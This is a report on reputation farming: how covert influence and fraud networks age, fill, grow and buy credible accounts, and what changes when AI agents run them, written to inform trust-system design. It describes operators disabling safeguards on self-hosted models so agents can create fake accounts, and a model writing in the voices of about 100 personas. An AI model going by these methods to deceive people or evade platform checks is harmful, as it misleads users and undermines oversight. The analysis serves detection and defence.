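# Reputation farming by automated accounts and the design of trust systems for AI agents

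## What is reputation farming, and why does it matter for AI agents?

Reputation farming is the practice of building a good record for an online account mainly to exploit the trust it brings. The account's operator may later use that trust to commit fraud, covertly influence politics or slip harmful code into software that other people use. The practice is older than modern AI, and people can do it by hand. It now matters for the design of trust systems for AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions online, such as posting, buying or submitting code, with little step-by-step human direction. People who run websites have to decide how far to trust an unknown agent, and a good track record is an obvious thing to ask for.

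In an invented example of reputation farming, someone opens an account called lensgarden in January on a site where photographers trade used equipment. The operator leaves it alone for six weeks, then starts selling lens caps, straps and filters, all for under $20, and ships every order promptly. Buyers leave good ratings. Software writes most of the account's posts, including patient answers to beginners' questions about film, and the moderators add one answer to the site's permanent guide. By September, lensgarden has 60 sales, 400 followers and no complaints, and two respected members have recommended it. In October, the operator lists twelve nonexistent camera bodies at $900 each. Twelve buyers pay, and the operator leaves with $10,800.

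The operator broke no rules until October. The filters worked and the advice was sound. A moderator who reviewed the account in September would have concluded, from accurate evidence, that it belonged to a model member.

### The two jobs of a reputation system

A reputation system gathers feedback on how people have behaved and shows it to those who may deal with them next. *Reputation Systems* (Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2000) explains why strangers need one by looking at how trust grows between people who already know each other. Each side learns about the other's abilities and dispositions from past dealings. Each also has a reason to behave well, because the other can return a favour or retaliate in future dealings. The political scientist Robert Axelrod called this second effect the "shadow of the future".

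Strangers who trade only once have no past dealings from which to predict each other's conduct, and no future dealings to give them a reason to behave well. This was normal on early eBay, where 89% of buyer-seller pairs in one five-month sample traded only once, according to *The Digitization of Word of Mouth* (Dellarocas, 2003), a survey of research on online feedback. A public record lets a buyer predict a seller's conduct from how the seller treated other people, and it makes a good name valuable enough that the seller has a reason to protect it.

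Both jobs rest on assumptions that lensgarden's operator violated. Prediction works if the person behind the account will go on acting from the same motives as before. The incentive works if that person wants to keep trading under the same name, and someone who plans to leave in October has no use for a good name in November. (The economics of that choice come later.)

### What people read into a record

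Most sites show several signals beside an account's name. People read account age as a sign of commitment, because the holder has stayed and avoided a ban. Good ratings suggest satisfied customers or partners, and a large following suggests that people find the account worth listening to. An accepted contribution, such as a code change that a project's maintainers have merged, is better evidence of competence, because someone who knows the subject has reviewed and approved it. An endorsement seems stronger still, because the endorser risks some of their own reputation on another person. Dellarocas describes a similar idea in Google's page ranking, where a link counted for more if the page it came from was itself widely linked to.

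Each signal is evidence of something that happened, from which readers must infer what the holder intends. Simple displays make it easy to do this too quickly. Dellarocas concluded from the early eBay studies that the total numbers of positive and negative ratings seemed to sway buyers most, followed by recent negative comments. Yet 99.1% of the comments that buyers left in the five-month sample were positive, so a clean record did little to distinguish sellers. Resnick and colleagues pointed out that a score alone also doesn't show whether the feedback came from low-value transactions. That information would have mattered to lensgarden's victims, who saw 60 good ratings and did not ask what the buyers had bought.

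Resnick and colleagues also mention signals other than records of past conduct, such as trading under a real name or having a physical shop. These are valuable partly because a cheated customer has somebody to pursue.

### The main terms

That somebody is the *principal*, the person or organisation that an agent acts for and that others can hold responsible for what it does. If a woman tells her AI agent to buy a kettle, she is the principal for the purchase. Lensgarden had a principal too, but the buyers could not find out who it was. Lensgarden was also an *automated account*, an account run wholly or mostly by software, whether or not its profile says so.

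A *dormant account* is one that someone creates early and keeps idle or harmless until they put it to use. Lensgarden sat idle for its first six weeks while the account aged.

*Reputation farming* includes months of real sales and useful answers if the operator intended from the start to exploit the resulting reputation. Researchers have used other names for this pattern. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) lists it as "oscillation", in which an actor builds a reputation and then exploits it, possibly more than once.

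*Reputation laundering* is the use of a farmed, bought or fabricated record to make deceptive activity look trustworthy. The October listings are an example, since few people would have sent $900 to an account with no history. The launderer may have bought the record from someone else. Dellarocas cites economic models in which incompetent traders buy good names in order to use them up. A record earned in one setting can also be used in another where it means little. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks*, warn that a single global score for AI agents would invite this kind of abuse, because an agent may behave quite differently in different kinds of work.

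In a *Sybil attack*, one party controls many identities that a system treats as independent. If lensgarden's operator had also owned fifteen of the buyer accounts, the site would have counted one interested party as fifteen satisfied customers. The attack is easy in an open network where an identity is just a cryptographic key, because creating a new one takes almost no effort. Real sellers who collude by agreeing to praise one another produce a similar distortion without false identities.

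*Whitewashing* means dropping an identity with a bad record and returning under a new one, as lensgarden's operator would do by opening a new shop in November under another name. Dellarocas described the full cycle in 2003, in which members build a good reputation, "milk it by cheating other members", and come back with a clean record. The usual defence is to distrust newcomers until they have earned trust in some way, which puts honest newcomers at a disadvantage.

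### Farming, ordinary ambition and spam

Nearly everyone who builds a reputation hopes to gain by it. A new seller may price the first few items low to collect ratings, and a young programmer may fix small bugs in famous projects to impress employers. Reputation farming differs from these in its purpose, which other people can't observe.

In the economic models that Dellarocas surveys, some sellers are always honest, while others are strategic and cheat whenever it is profitable. As long as the future gains from a good reputation are large enough, a strategic seller does best by imitating an honest one and consistently delivering good quality. During that period both kinds of seller can produce the same record, so studying the record more closely will not distinguish them.

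A later betrayal does not prove that an account's reputation was farmed. A seller who trades honestly for five years, falls into debt and then cheats customers has abused a reputation without having farmed it. An investigator needs evidence beyond the account's history of good behavior to call it farmed, for example that one operator prepared forty similar accounts in the same week.

A case from February 2026 shows how unclear it can be whether the label applies. Nolan Lawson, who maintains a database program called PouchDB, received an email from an AI agent using the name Kai Gritun. The agent cited its accepted contributions to another project as a reason to let it work on his, according to CSO Online's *Open source maintainers being targeted by AI agent* (2026). Apostol's *AI Agent Targets OSS Maintainers with Autonomous Pull Requests, Bypassing Human Detection* reports that the account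 had opened more than 100 pull requests, or proposed code changes, in two weeks. Lawson's employer, the security company Socket, called this reputation farming but acknowledged that the activity was non-malicious and had passed human review, CSO Online reported. The account was also advertising paid help with setting up AI agents, and a human freelancer who did the same would be seeking business, though in a rather pushy way. Whether the case meets the definition used here remains open, because nobody has shown an intention to abuse the trust. Socket's worry about what such a record could later make possible is still reasonable.

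Spam is easier to distinguish from reputation farming. A spammer sends a lot of poor material and needs only a small fraction of it to get through, so the spammer's reputation hardly matters, whereas farming depends on work that other people find good. In March 2026, open-source maintainers complained of a flood of AI-written security reports that lacked specific details and identified no genuine errors, according to Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026). An account that files such reports wastes the maintainers' time and gives them a reason to ignore whatever it sends next, while a farmer wants them to trust its next submission. Volume alone doesn't distinguish the two, since Kai Gritun worked at a spammer's pace and still had changes accepted.

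### Why "bot or human?" is the wrong test

Lensgarden's posts came mostly from software, so a good bot detector might have protected the twelve buyers if the site had banned all automation. However, such a ban now shuts out many honest people.

Meta released its personal agent, Muse, on 8 September 2026. Six weeks later Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told analysts that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set one up, and that a quarter of them, or at least 2.5 million people, used it daily. *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that shopping was the most common use and that the average purchase was over $200. The number of set-ups overstates regular use. In the first weeks, just over 3 million people gave Muse at least one prompt a week, and more than 4 million used it weekly in some way, according to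 internal data reported in The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users*.

OpenAI's rival agents, called Dots, can browse the web, send email and make purchases through accounts the user connects. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reports that they launched in September for subscribers paying $100 a month and reached the $20 plan on 2 December, but it gives no user count. Other people run agents on their own devices. The best-known program for this, OpenClaw, had about 388,000 stars on the code-hosting site GitHub by late August, according to GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral* (2026). Stars are closer to bookmarks than to installations, so that figure measures interest more than use.

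Much of what these agents do would look suspicious to an old-fashioned filter. In one example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a Dot notices a $300 price cut on a television its user bought a few weeks earlier, checks the shop's price-match policy and, once the user approves, starts a refund request. The request is legitimate, even though it comes from software.

The agent may also visit the shop through the customer's own account. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) explains that Dots can sign in to websites with passwords the customer has stored. The shop then sees an account with perhaps ten years of human purchases, although software is making the current request, so the account can't be classed simply as human or bot. The purchase history is still useful evidence about the customer, but it reveals little about how reliably the agent will act.

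Cloudflare, a company that filters traffic for websites, has reached the same conclusion. Its *Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026) argues that site owners need to know about intent and behaviour, noting that "there are wanted bots and there are unwanted humans." By Cloudflare's count, bots now make roughly 57% of web requests, according to The Next Web's *The web is now mostly bots*. That figure measures traffic, which a few busy crawlers can inflate, so it does not mean that 57% of accounts are automated.

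Two separate questions are in play: who does the work, and whether the purpose is honest. They give four cases.

| | Honest purpose | Deceptive purpose |
|---|---|---|
| **A human does the work** | A collector sells spare lenses under a pseudonym | A seller earns good ratings by hand, then takes money for cameras that do not exist |
| **Software does the work** | A Dot asks a shop for a refund with its user's approval | AI personas pose as unconnected citizens who happen to agree |

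A test for humanity checks whether an account is run by a person, but people hurt by deception care whether the account is deceptive. A site that admits only humans turns away the Dot and lets in the seller with the imaginary cameras. Detecting automation is still useful, as Cloudflare also accepts, because software lets one operator run far more accounts than a person could manage by hand. Signs of automation can therefore help a site judge the scale of an operation, but they are only weak evidence of its intent.

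Deceptive automated accounts alarm researchers most. The Max Planck Society's *AI “swarms” could quietly threaten democracy* summarises a group's warning in the journal *Science* about the next generation of influence operations. These could use "swarms" of AI personas that keep persistent identities and memories, vary their tone and fake public agreement. Persistence matters most for reputation, because a persona that remembers its own past can stay in character for as long as it takes to build a good record.

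Accounts can also move between the four cases. For example, a hobbyist may build up a profile honestly over several years and then sell it to a buyer who uses software to run it. The profile still shows the same ratings, followers and joining date after the sale.

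## How do covert networks build credible accounts before using them?

Most public evidence about reputation farming comes from networks that platforms found and removed. The platforms publish descriptions of how these networks worked, occasionally with the posts themselves. Researchers have added to this evidence by buying fake accounts and fake engagement from sellers. Together, platforms and researchers have documented five ways to prepare an account. Operators let it age, fill it with harmless posts, build an audience for it, invent an institution to back it, or acquire an account that someone else has already made credible. Many networks combine several of these methods.

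### The Internet Research Agency

The Internet Research Agency, a Russian company, ran a covert propaganda campaign aimed at American voters before and after the 2016 presidential election. In October 2018 Twitter published the tweets it had found from the campaign, nearly 10 million from 3,836 accounts. The security company Symantec analysed the archive in *Twitterbots* and found that the agency had registered many of the accounts long before using them. On average, 177 days passed between an account's creation and its first tweet.

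Symantec counted 123 main accounts, each with at least 10,000 followers. These mostly published new material and often posed as local newspapers or political groups. The other 3,713 accounts usually posed as private individuals and retweeted what the main accounts wrote. In May 2014 alone, the agency set up 514 of these supporting accounts, along with seven fake news outlets.

The fake outlets had names such as "New Orleans Online" and "El Paso Top News". The agency created most of them between May and August 2014 and left them idle until January 2015, when most started tweeting. Software ran 96% of them without human help, sharing new blog posts as it found them. A reader who came across one in the autumn of 2016 would have seen what looked like a two-year-old local news service with a long archive.

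The 177-day average is imperfect evidence of planning. Linvill and Warren (2020), in *Engaging with others*, call the creation dates an unreliable guide to when accounts joined the operation, because many had sat idle for years before then. A few very old accounts can raise an average substantially, and idleness alone doesn't prove a plan. The fake newspapers are better evidence, since the agency registered most of them within four months and used them together.

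Linvill and Warren studied what the accounts did once they became active. Using English-language tweets from 2015 to 2017, they sorted the accounts by theme and measured the weekly shares of original posts, replies and retweets. They also separated contact with other agency accounts from contact with outsiders. A commercial archive supplied follower counts for most of the tweets. For comparison, they drew a random sample of 200,000 retweets from ordinary users discussing Donald Trump or Hillary Clinton in the first week of October 2016.

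Accounts posing as right-wing or left-wing Americans went through three phases. They first replied to prominent people in the circle they wanted to join. These replies fell from about 15% of an average account's output to less than 5% over its first 1,000 tweets. In the second phase, roughly half of the accounts' output was their own material and half was retweets of outsiders, and their average follower counts rose. The third phase began in September and October 2016, when the accounts posted far more often and over 90% of their posts were retweets of people outside the agency. They promoted more than 100,000 outside accounts this way between October 2016 and May 2017.

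Linvill and Warren offer good evidence that the first phase, heavy replying, was not simply a reaction to the election calendar. A second batch of right-wing accounts appeared in early 2016, and the right-wing group went through a second spell of heavy replying that summer, long after the first batch had finished that phase. The last phase is harder to separate from the election, because both political groups entered it within weeks of each other. A third group, which ran joke hashtag games, never entered the last phase and dwindled during 2017.

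Lensgarden's operator used a good reputation to take money from the people who had given it, whereas the agency's accounts used theirs to make other people more prominent. The people they retweeted had fewer followers, and were less often verified by Twitter, than the people ordinary political users retweeted. They mostly shared the fake account's professed politics. Linvill and Warren think the agency was probably trying to promote real people whose views already suited it. Anyone who checked the author of a retweeted post would have found a genuine person.

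The study covers one operation, and it depends on Twitter's identification of the accounts, which the company did not fully explain.

### Leaving accounts to age

Scammers now store accounts on a much larger scale than the agency did. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) describes more than 575,000 Facebook accounts that somebody mass-produced, mostly in Pakistan, and left almost entirely dormant. Meta believes the operator used scripts to register the accounts in bursts, then stored them so that they would look aged. It thinks one group probably made the accounts for others to use, though it couldn't rule out a single operator who intended to both make and use them. Meta disabled the accounts before they had engaged with anyone, so it inferred their purpose from how the operator made them.

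Dormant accounts are hard for a fraud detector to identify because they have no posts, few connections and no habits. In this case, the names exposed the network. The operator's software had apparently strung together Hindi characters without following the rules of the language. A real name such as Ujjwal Kashyap, written in Hindi, begins with a vowel letter and joins some of its consonants into clusters. The software instead repeated one consonant three times and then another three times, producing names no Hindi speaker could pronounce. Meta compares the result to calling someone "SSSSS KKKKK". Other signals at registration also distinguished the accounts.

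This crude mistake helped Meta find the network. The case shows that someone keeps hundreds of thousands of accounts in storage, but it can't be used to estimate how many accounts with better names remain.

Political operators also keep spare accounts in case they lose their main ones. The Internet Research Agency's most successful account, TEN_GOP, posed as a group of Tennessee Republicans. The agency opened a second account, ELEVEN_GOP, and openly described it as a backup. According to Symantec, the backup reached about 59,000 followers. Meta found that an Iranian network aimed at Azerbaijan also held accounts in reserve so that its invented news brands could continue after a takedown.

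### Posting harmless material

An old but empty account still looks odd, so operators add content to it. A clear recent case comes from Hungary, which held a parliamentary election in April 2026. Meta removed six Facebook accounts and four Pages run from Russia. (A Page is a public Facebook profile for a business, publication or cause, which people manage through ordinary accounts.) Meta classed the network as *coordinated inauthentic behaviour*, its term for accounts that work together under false identities to mislead people.

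The operators created some of the Pages months in advance, posted legitimate news on them and then left them dormant. Just before the campaign began, the operators reactivated them, renamed them all at the same time and presented them as local Hungarian and Ukrainian media. They then bought political advertisements, without declaring them as political, to spread AI-generated stories from fake news sites that attacked the opposition, especially the Tisza party. About 15,200 accounts followed the Pages.

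The early posts were true, as lensgarden's camera advice was, but that didn't show that later stories would be, particularly after the Pages were renamed. Meta did not disclose how many of the followers joined before the renaming, so it isn't clear how much trust the Pages had gained from the earlier news.

Criminal groups also build credible accounts, but with less political content. In 2025 Meta removed over 10.9 million Facebook and Instagram accounts in its effort against criminal syndicates that run scam centres, many of them in South-East Asia. According to Meta's *H1 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026), most of the syndicates' accounts carried "lifestyle" pictures of travel, food, fashion and luxuries. One account run from Cambodia posed as a British influencer whose face never appeared. Meta suspects that the scammers hid the face so they could decide later how to portray the influencer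 if a victim asked for a live video call.

Such pictures can precede almost any fraud. Meta disabled most of the accounts before they contacted anyone, so it often could not tell which scam the operators planned or whom they meant to cheat. An investigator who catches an account during preparation will usually have this difficulty, because the harmful act that would show its purpose has not yet happened. The preparation was also often thin, with photographs that looked like stock images and drew few likes or comments.

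In Taiwan, fraudsters ran Pages that posted harmless, useful information about the latest shopping deals and invited people to follow. They then sent private messages with links to fake parcel-delivery sites. Meta blocked more than 10,000 web domains connected with the scheme.

### Gathering an audience

Some operators pay for their first followers. Meta removed a network of 8 Facebook accounts, 24 Pages and 6 Instagram accounts that was run from France and Spain and targeted France and seven African countries, including Mali, Chad and Senegal. The investigation led to freelancers who Meta believes were working for Russian individuals. Some of the fake profiles that ran the Pages seem to have come from account farms, which produce accounts for sale.

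The operators gave the Pages local names and regional detail. They then ran patriotic advertisements with no political content, which avoided Meta's rules on political advertising and attracted real followers. Once people were following the Pages, the operators showed them political messages in unpaid posts. In France the posts attacked Ukraine, and in the Sahel, the region south of the Sahara, they promoted military cooperation with Moscow. About 184,200 accounts followed the Pages, and the operators spent around $21,400 on advertising.

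A rule that covers only advertisements will miss this, because the ads were unobjectionable and the political content was sent without paid promotion. The followers had chosen to follow the Page for its non-political content.

An Iranian network that Meta removed in late 2025 tried to reach influencers' existing followers instead of paying for an audience. It had 294 Instagram accounts, 8 Facebook accounts and 2 Pages, and grew out of an operation that Meta believes began on X in 2024. A small set of "creators" had detailed backstories. Their personas included an American political scientist with a doctorate, a women's rights activist and an Albanian cartoonist. They mixed political posts with general news. They also reshared posts by well-known pro-Palestinian voices and tagged the authors, apparently hoping that a real influencer would respond. A larger group of "amplifiers" liked and commented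 on the creators' posts to make them look popular.

Accounts can gain many followers even when almost nobody engages with their posts. About 41,000 accounts followed the network on Instagram, but Meta found that the operation had negligible engagement from authentic communities and had not built an authentic audience before the takedown. Meta did not disclose who the followers were. They may have been other fake accounts, people who follow back anyone who follows them, or real users who never read a post.

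### Inventing an institution

A fake persona is more convincing with an employer. One Russian network invented the International Burke Institute, supposedly an academic think tank in Israel. The operators devised a "Burke Sovereignty Index" that supposedly measured each country's independence, and cited it to argue that various states were losing their sovereignty to the United States, NATO and the European Union. On Instagram, they used AI-generated personas posing as analysts, investigative journalists and former government employees, with profile photos and matching videos of the same nonexistent people talking to the camera. They also posted fabricated papers by fictitious authors on genuine academic research platforms. Meta found the network after OpenAI shared information about it.

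Anyone who looked up the institute could have found a website, an index, pictures of its staff and papers in a research archive. These would have seemed to be independent evidence, although one operator had made all of them. This is the same trick as a Sybil attack, except that the false identities include an organisation and a body of scholarship.

Other networks, on both sides of the war in Ukraine, posed as pollsters or local news outlets. In a campaign aimed partly at Moldova, Russian operators set up a fictitious research institute, ran surveys with leading, emotionally charged questions and advertised the answers as trustworthy statistics. A pro-Ukrainian network that Meta traced to a Ukrainian living in Bulgaria ran local-looking news sites in several countries. It mixed its political material with original AI-written articles and ran Facebook and Instagram accounts for the fake journalists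 named in the bylines.

### Buying and renting accounts

An operator with money can skip much of this work. Most platforms verify new users with a code sent to a mobile phone, so anyone who wants thousands of accounts needs thousands of numbers, which sellers with large banks of SIM cards supply. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* describes an index of these sellers' prices that Cambridge researchers launched in December 2025. The *Science* paper behind the index, *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), covers 197 countries and more than 500 platforms.

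Over the year to July 2025, one verification cost an average of $4.93 in Japan and $3.24 in Australia, but only $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in the United Kingdom and $0.08 in Russia. The Cambridge researchers attribute the high prices to the cost of SIM cards and to rules that require photo identification. Prices also varied by platform, with global averages of $0.08 for Meta, $0.10 for X, $0.89 for Telegram and $1.02 for WhatsApp.

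The team also found that in the 30 days before 61 national elections, prices rose by an average of 12% for Telegram and 15% for WhatsApp. The researchers suspect that influence operations were buying. They found no link between elections and prices for Facebook or Instagram. Their explanation is that Telegram and WhatsApp accounts are tied to visible phone numbers, so an operator needs local numbers, while a Facebook account registered in one country can post about an election in another without anyone noticing where it was registered.

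These prices are for verifying a new account, not for buying an aged or trusted one, but they suggest how cheaply farming can start. At the global average of $0.08 each, verifying 575,000 accounts would cost about $46,000. The operator in Pakistan may have paid more or less, but that is a small sum for half a million identities, and leaving them idle afterwards costs almost nothing.

Researchers at a NATO-affiliated centre in Riga buy engagement from ready-made fake accounts. In the latest round, described in *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts, 2026), they made 126 non-political posts on seven platforms in autumn 2025 and paid commercial sellers for followers, likes, views, shares and comments. They identified 30,011 fake accounts that delivered the orders. Five weeks later, the platforms had removed 50.4% of these accounts on average, up from 13%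 in 2024, although the rate ranged from 4% on TikTok to 96% on the Russian network VKontakte.

Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues found that a fake Instagram account sold for less than one euro cent, a Facebook account for about 9 cents and a VKontakte account for about 72. The Instagram figure is less than a tenth of Cambridge's price for verifying a single Instagram account, but the two teams sampled different markets at different times, and a retail verification may cost more than a bulk seller pays. The prices are best read as rough magnitudes. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues interpret higher prices partly as a sign that a platform is working harder to keep fake accounts out.

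They also bought accounts already set up to run advertisements on Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube. These cost considerably more than ordinary fake accounts, especially on YouTube. Advertising from purchased accounts brought 206,234 views and 200 likes for €130. This itemised figure is more reliable than the publication's total of €252, which it gives for two different sets of purchases. The platform itself delivers an advertising account's message, whereas an ordinary fake account can only like or share a post, which others may not see.

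Networks can also rent credible accounts. In its first-half report, Meta said it had sent cease-and-desist letters to eight former Meta Business Partners. Some of their services claimed to restore banned accounts, and others rented out access to trusted accounts, which helped clients avoid Meta's enforcement. Meta didn't give prices or the number of accounts. A rented account, unlike a farmed one, may have an entirely honest record. Its owner earned the trust and still holds the account, but the record doesn't describe the client who now uses it.

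Buyers of fake engagement have varied aims. The accounts in the NATO test mostly promoted cryptocurrency scams, commercial advertising and other non-political material, but the same pool also boosted Indian politicians, critics of Argentina's president and praise for China's armed forces. The business isn't necessarily large. One seller based in Russia took an estimated $265,261 over two years. Latvia's financial intelligence unit helped to trace the payments.

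### Does preparation pay?

If careful preparation increased reach, the best-prepared networks should have the most followers. The nine case studies in Meta's second-half report provide a preliminary check. Follower counts are approximate, and adding the Page and Instagram columns could count some accounts twice.

| Network | Main preparation | Page followers | Instagram followers | Advertising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
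| France and Spain | Non-political ads first, politics later | 184,200 | 5,400 | $21,400 |
| Israel, for hire | Local brands with automated commenters | 32,500 | 248,000 | $100 |
| Iran, aimed at Africa | Activist personas with local faces | 12,800 | 4,200 | None reported |
| Russia, aimed at Hungary | Real news, dormancy, renaming | 15,200 | None reported | $1,400 |
| Russia, Burke Institute | Invented think tank and staff | 200 | 200 | $6,400 |
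| Ukraine and Bulgaria | News sites with fake journalists | None reported | 500 | None reported |
| Russia, several regions | Invented pollsters and local personas | 64,600 | None reported | $27,600 |
| Iran, aimed at Azerbaijan | Single-topic news brands | 23,600 | 77,200 | None reported |
| Iran, aimed at the US | American personas running meme accounts | None reported | 79,400 | None reported |

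All nine networks prepared in some way, but preparation didn't guarantee an audience, and their follower counts differed by a factor of several hundred. The Burke Institute, perhaps the most elaborate fiction of the nine, had about 200 followers on each service. The French and Spanish network used a simpler method and had 184,200.

The closest example of an operation that doesn't build credible accounts first is Doppelganger, a Russian campaign that Meta first reported in 2022. Since late 2024, its main branch has produced very large numbers of crude advertisements, with a few words over a picture and no link, without building personas or an audience. Meta says that its automated systems usually block the advertisements before anyone sees them. Compared with that result, 184,200 followers looks like strong evidence that taking time to build credible accounts helps.

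The comparison is weak, though, because the two differ in nearly everything else. Doppelganger tries to reach people through advertisements and doesn't seek followers, so a low follower count wouldn't mean it had failed at its own aims. The organisations behind it have recently started smaller campaigns that do build media brands and personas, and these allow a fairer comparison. One, aimed at the European Union and Ukraine, had about 1,300 Page followers. Another, aimed at Armenia's June 2026 election, had about 9,600 on Facebook and 10,400 on Instagram. These figures suggest that preparation helps these operators gain some audience, though they are far below 184,200.

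Advertising also makes it harder to tell how much a slow build-up helps an account gain followers. The French and Spanish network spent money on ads partly to gain followers, so some of its followers came from that spending. Spending alone doesn't explain the follower counts either. The Burke network spent $6,400 and had a few hundred followers, while the Israeli one spent about $100 and had 248,000 on Instagram, where it also used automated accounts to inflate engagement. Meta does not publish when followers arrived or which of them came through an advertisement, so nobody outside the company can separate the effect of a slow build-up from the effect of advertising.

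The cases are also a selected group. Meta says it aims to report comprehensively on the influence networks it disrupts, so the main gap is the networks it never found. That gap may matter. Meta reported acting against the Russian network before Hungary's election, but *The Enforcement Gap*, by Voltsichina, Molnár and colleagues, documents apparent systemic failures of platform enforcement during the same campaign. If the best-prepared networks escape detection, Meta's cases will understate what preparation achieves. The cases could also overstate it, because a network that stays hidden longer has more time to collect followers, and a high count may reflect slow detection more than skill.

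The older Internet Research Agency archive is better in one respect, since a single operator ran all the accounts and Twitter released them together. In that archive, an account's age seems to have mattered less for getting retweets than whether it posted partisan material. Four of the long-standing fake local news outlets were among the twenty most followed English-language accounts in Symantec's analysis, but none was among the twenty most retweeted. The New York one posted more than 58,000 English tweets and attracted about 67,000 followers, but it received fewer than 104,000 retweets. TEN_GOP, a partisan account that the agency created only in November 2015 and apparently ran by hand, posted under 11,000 tweets and received over 6 million retweets, nearly all from outside the agency's own network.

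Much of the growth in followers also went to a few accounts. Linvill and Warren found that mean follower counts rose through the growth phase, while the medians were flatter, especially among the left-wing accounts. An operator who can't tell in advance which persona will catch on has a reason to prepare many, and software makes that easier.

Operators seem undecided about how much preparation is worthwhile. The organisations behind Doppelganger responded to years of blocking by adding more carefully built campaigns alongside the crude one. The Iranian operators behind the political scientist and the cartoonist instead gave up most of their persona-building after Meta removed their network. They tried to return with quickly made accounts that did little except comment, plus some dormant American personas that Meta thinks they were saving for later. Both choices make sense if preparation helps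 only when an account survives long enough to be used.

Reach may be the wrong measure of success for some networks. A fake institute needs only one journalist or official to cite its index, and twelve buyers were enough for lensgarden. Sellers can charge more for an account that is ready to advertise, which suggests that customers value what an account is allowed to do as well as how many followers it has.

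## What changes when AI agents do the farming?

AI agents reduce the human labour needed to build a believable history, and they let one operator run many personas, each with a memory of its own past. They can also do work that people want, such as fixing software, and so earn a reputation that used to require a skilled person.

### The cost of a believable history

The Internet Research Agency used software to run its fake newspapers but apparently ran its most successful persona, TEN_GOP, by hand. Conversation took the most work because someone had to read what other people wrote and answer in character.

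Suppose, for illustration, that a convincing persona needs five posts a day for 180 days, and that a worker spends four minutes on each post. One persona would take 60 hours, and a hundred would take 6,000 hours, or about a year's work for three full-time staff. A language model could write the same 90,000 posts for a small fraction of one salary.

Meta found some form of generative AI in every influence network in its second-half report, whereas a year earlier it had been an occasional tactic of the best-resourced groups. The network that targeted Armenia's election made videos whose characters matched its accounts' AI-generated profile photos, which Meta says would once have taken significant manual effort. A fraud network of more than 500,000 accounts and Pages also used AI-generated posts to attract comments and likes and so find targets for gift-card fraud.

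Reputation farming takes more than labour. Most platforms still require a phone number for a new account, and AI can't make an account age faster. A model can write two years of posts in an afternoon, but it can't publish them on Facebook with two-year-old dates. An operator who wants an old account must still wait or buy one. AI reduces the labour of waiting, because software can keep the account plausibly active in the meantime.

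Some operators of fake accounts are posting less, even though AI has made writing easier. Two Six Technologies' *More Sophistication, Less Slop*, a summary of a contractor's research on covert Russian and Chinese accounts, reports that these accounts halved their posting between 2024 and 2026. On X, the number of active accounts fluctuated between 5,000 and 11,000 for each country, with no major increase. The company concludes that the operators are probably using AI to improve their posts and have not widely adopted agents to create accounts. Its figures cover only the accounts it recognised as fake, so they would miss newer, more convincing ones.

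### Many characters, one operator

A person who runs ten false identities has to remember which one is a nurse and which one moved to Atlanta. Software can store those details in a file and check them before each post.

Anthropic, which makes Claude, described an early case in *Operating Multi-Client Influence Networks Across Platforms* (2025). A commercial operator used Claude to run about 100 accounts on Facebook and X for several clients. The operator kept a structured record of each account's persona, and Claude wrote comments in that persona's voice and language. Claude also decided whether each account should like, share, comment on or ignore a post. The accounts engaged with tens of thousands of real users. None of the posts went viral, but Anthropic judged that the operator cared more about keeping the accounts going and building relationships.

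That is close to reputation farming, though Anthropic did not show that the operator planned a later betrayal. The accounts were already promoting the clients' views, mostly moderate ones, while they built their histories. Because an account can build a reputation and use it at the same time, it is difficult to say when the farming stopped.

The Israeli for-hire network in Meta's report divided the work differently. Many of its 1,044 Instagram accounts and 215 Facebook accounts were simple automated ones that existed to make a few main accounts look popular, so they needed hardly any history of their own. The operators connected them to a commercial AI service that wrote comments to fit whatever the main account had posted. They called this arrangement "Mother-Child".

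Frenkel, Tan and Volz reported in the *New York Times* article *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns* (18 September 2026) that operators in Iran, China and Israel had built agents on freely downloadable Chinese models. Hundreds of these agents opened fake accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok, filled them with false posts about politics and current events, and coordinated the accounts' messages. Unnamed US officials called this one of the first times that agents using Chinese models had handled every stage of an influence campaign. The people who described the campaigns also called them crude.

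In most cases the operators had switched off the safeguards that would normally stop a model from creating fake accounts. They could do this because they could modify the models and run them on their own hardware, where no AI company can intervene. Anthropic could study the 100-account operation because the operator used its service. When an operator runs a downloaded model instead, no AI company can observe the operation, so social media platforms have to do more of the detection.

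The Iranian campaign posed as ordinary Americans in major cities, spread memes and criticism of the Republican Party, and tagged journalists and politicians. Nearly 80,000 people followed its accounts, according to the *New York Times* report. The campaign appears to be a network that Meta had described in August, with 35 accounts, about 79,400 Instagram followers and the same tactics. Yet Meta's description of the network mentions some AI-generated content but not agents. In the same publication, Meta said it had "not yet seen" hostile groups use agents extensively at scale.

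Both descriptions could be right. Thirty-five accounts is not large scale, but the officials may have had evidence from outside Meta's platforms. The strongest claim, that agents ran the campaign from start to finish, comes from unnamed sources in the newspaper's report, and crediting the agents with all 80,000 followers would be a mistake. A Meta spokesperson called the network's engagement "meaningful but limited" in Axios' *Meta disrupts Iran-linked AI operation targeting politicians, journalists* (2026). The operators also messaged prominent politicians and news outlets to propose working together, without success.

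One of the Israeli campaigns is harder still to classify. US officials attributed it to IntelEye, a Tel Aviv company whose agents created thousands of accounts and joined discussions of Israel's coming election. Some posts supported Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu and others opposed him. IntelEye said it was running a defensive experiment on how people might misuse AI models, according to The Express Tribune's *Iran, China used AI agents in novel influence campaigns* (2026). Posting on both sides is consistent with a test, but an operator trying to inflame an argument might do the same.

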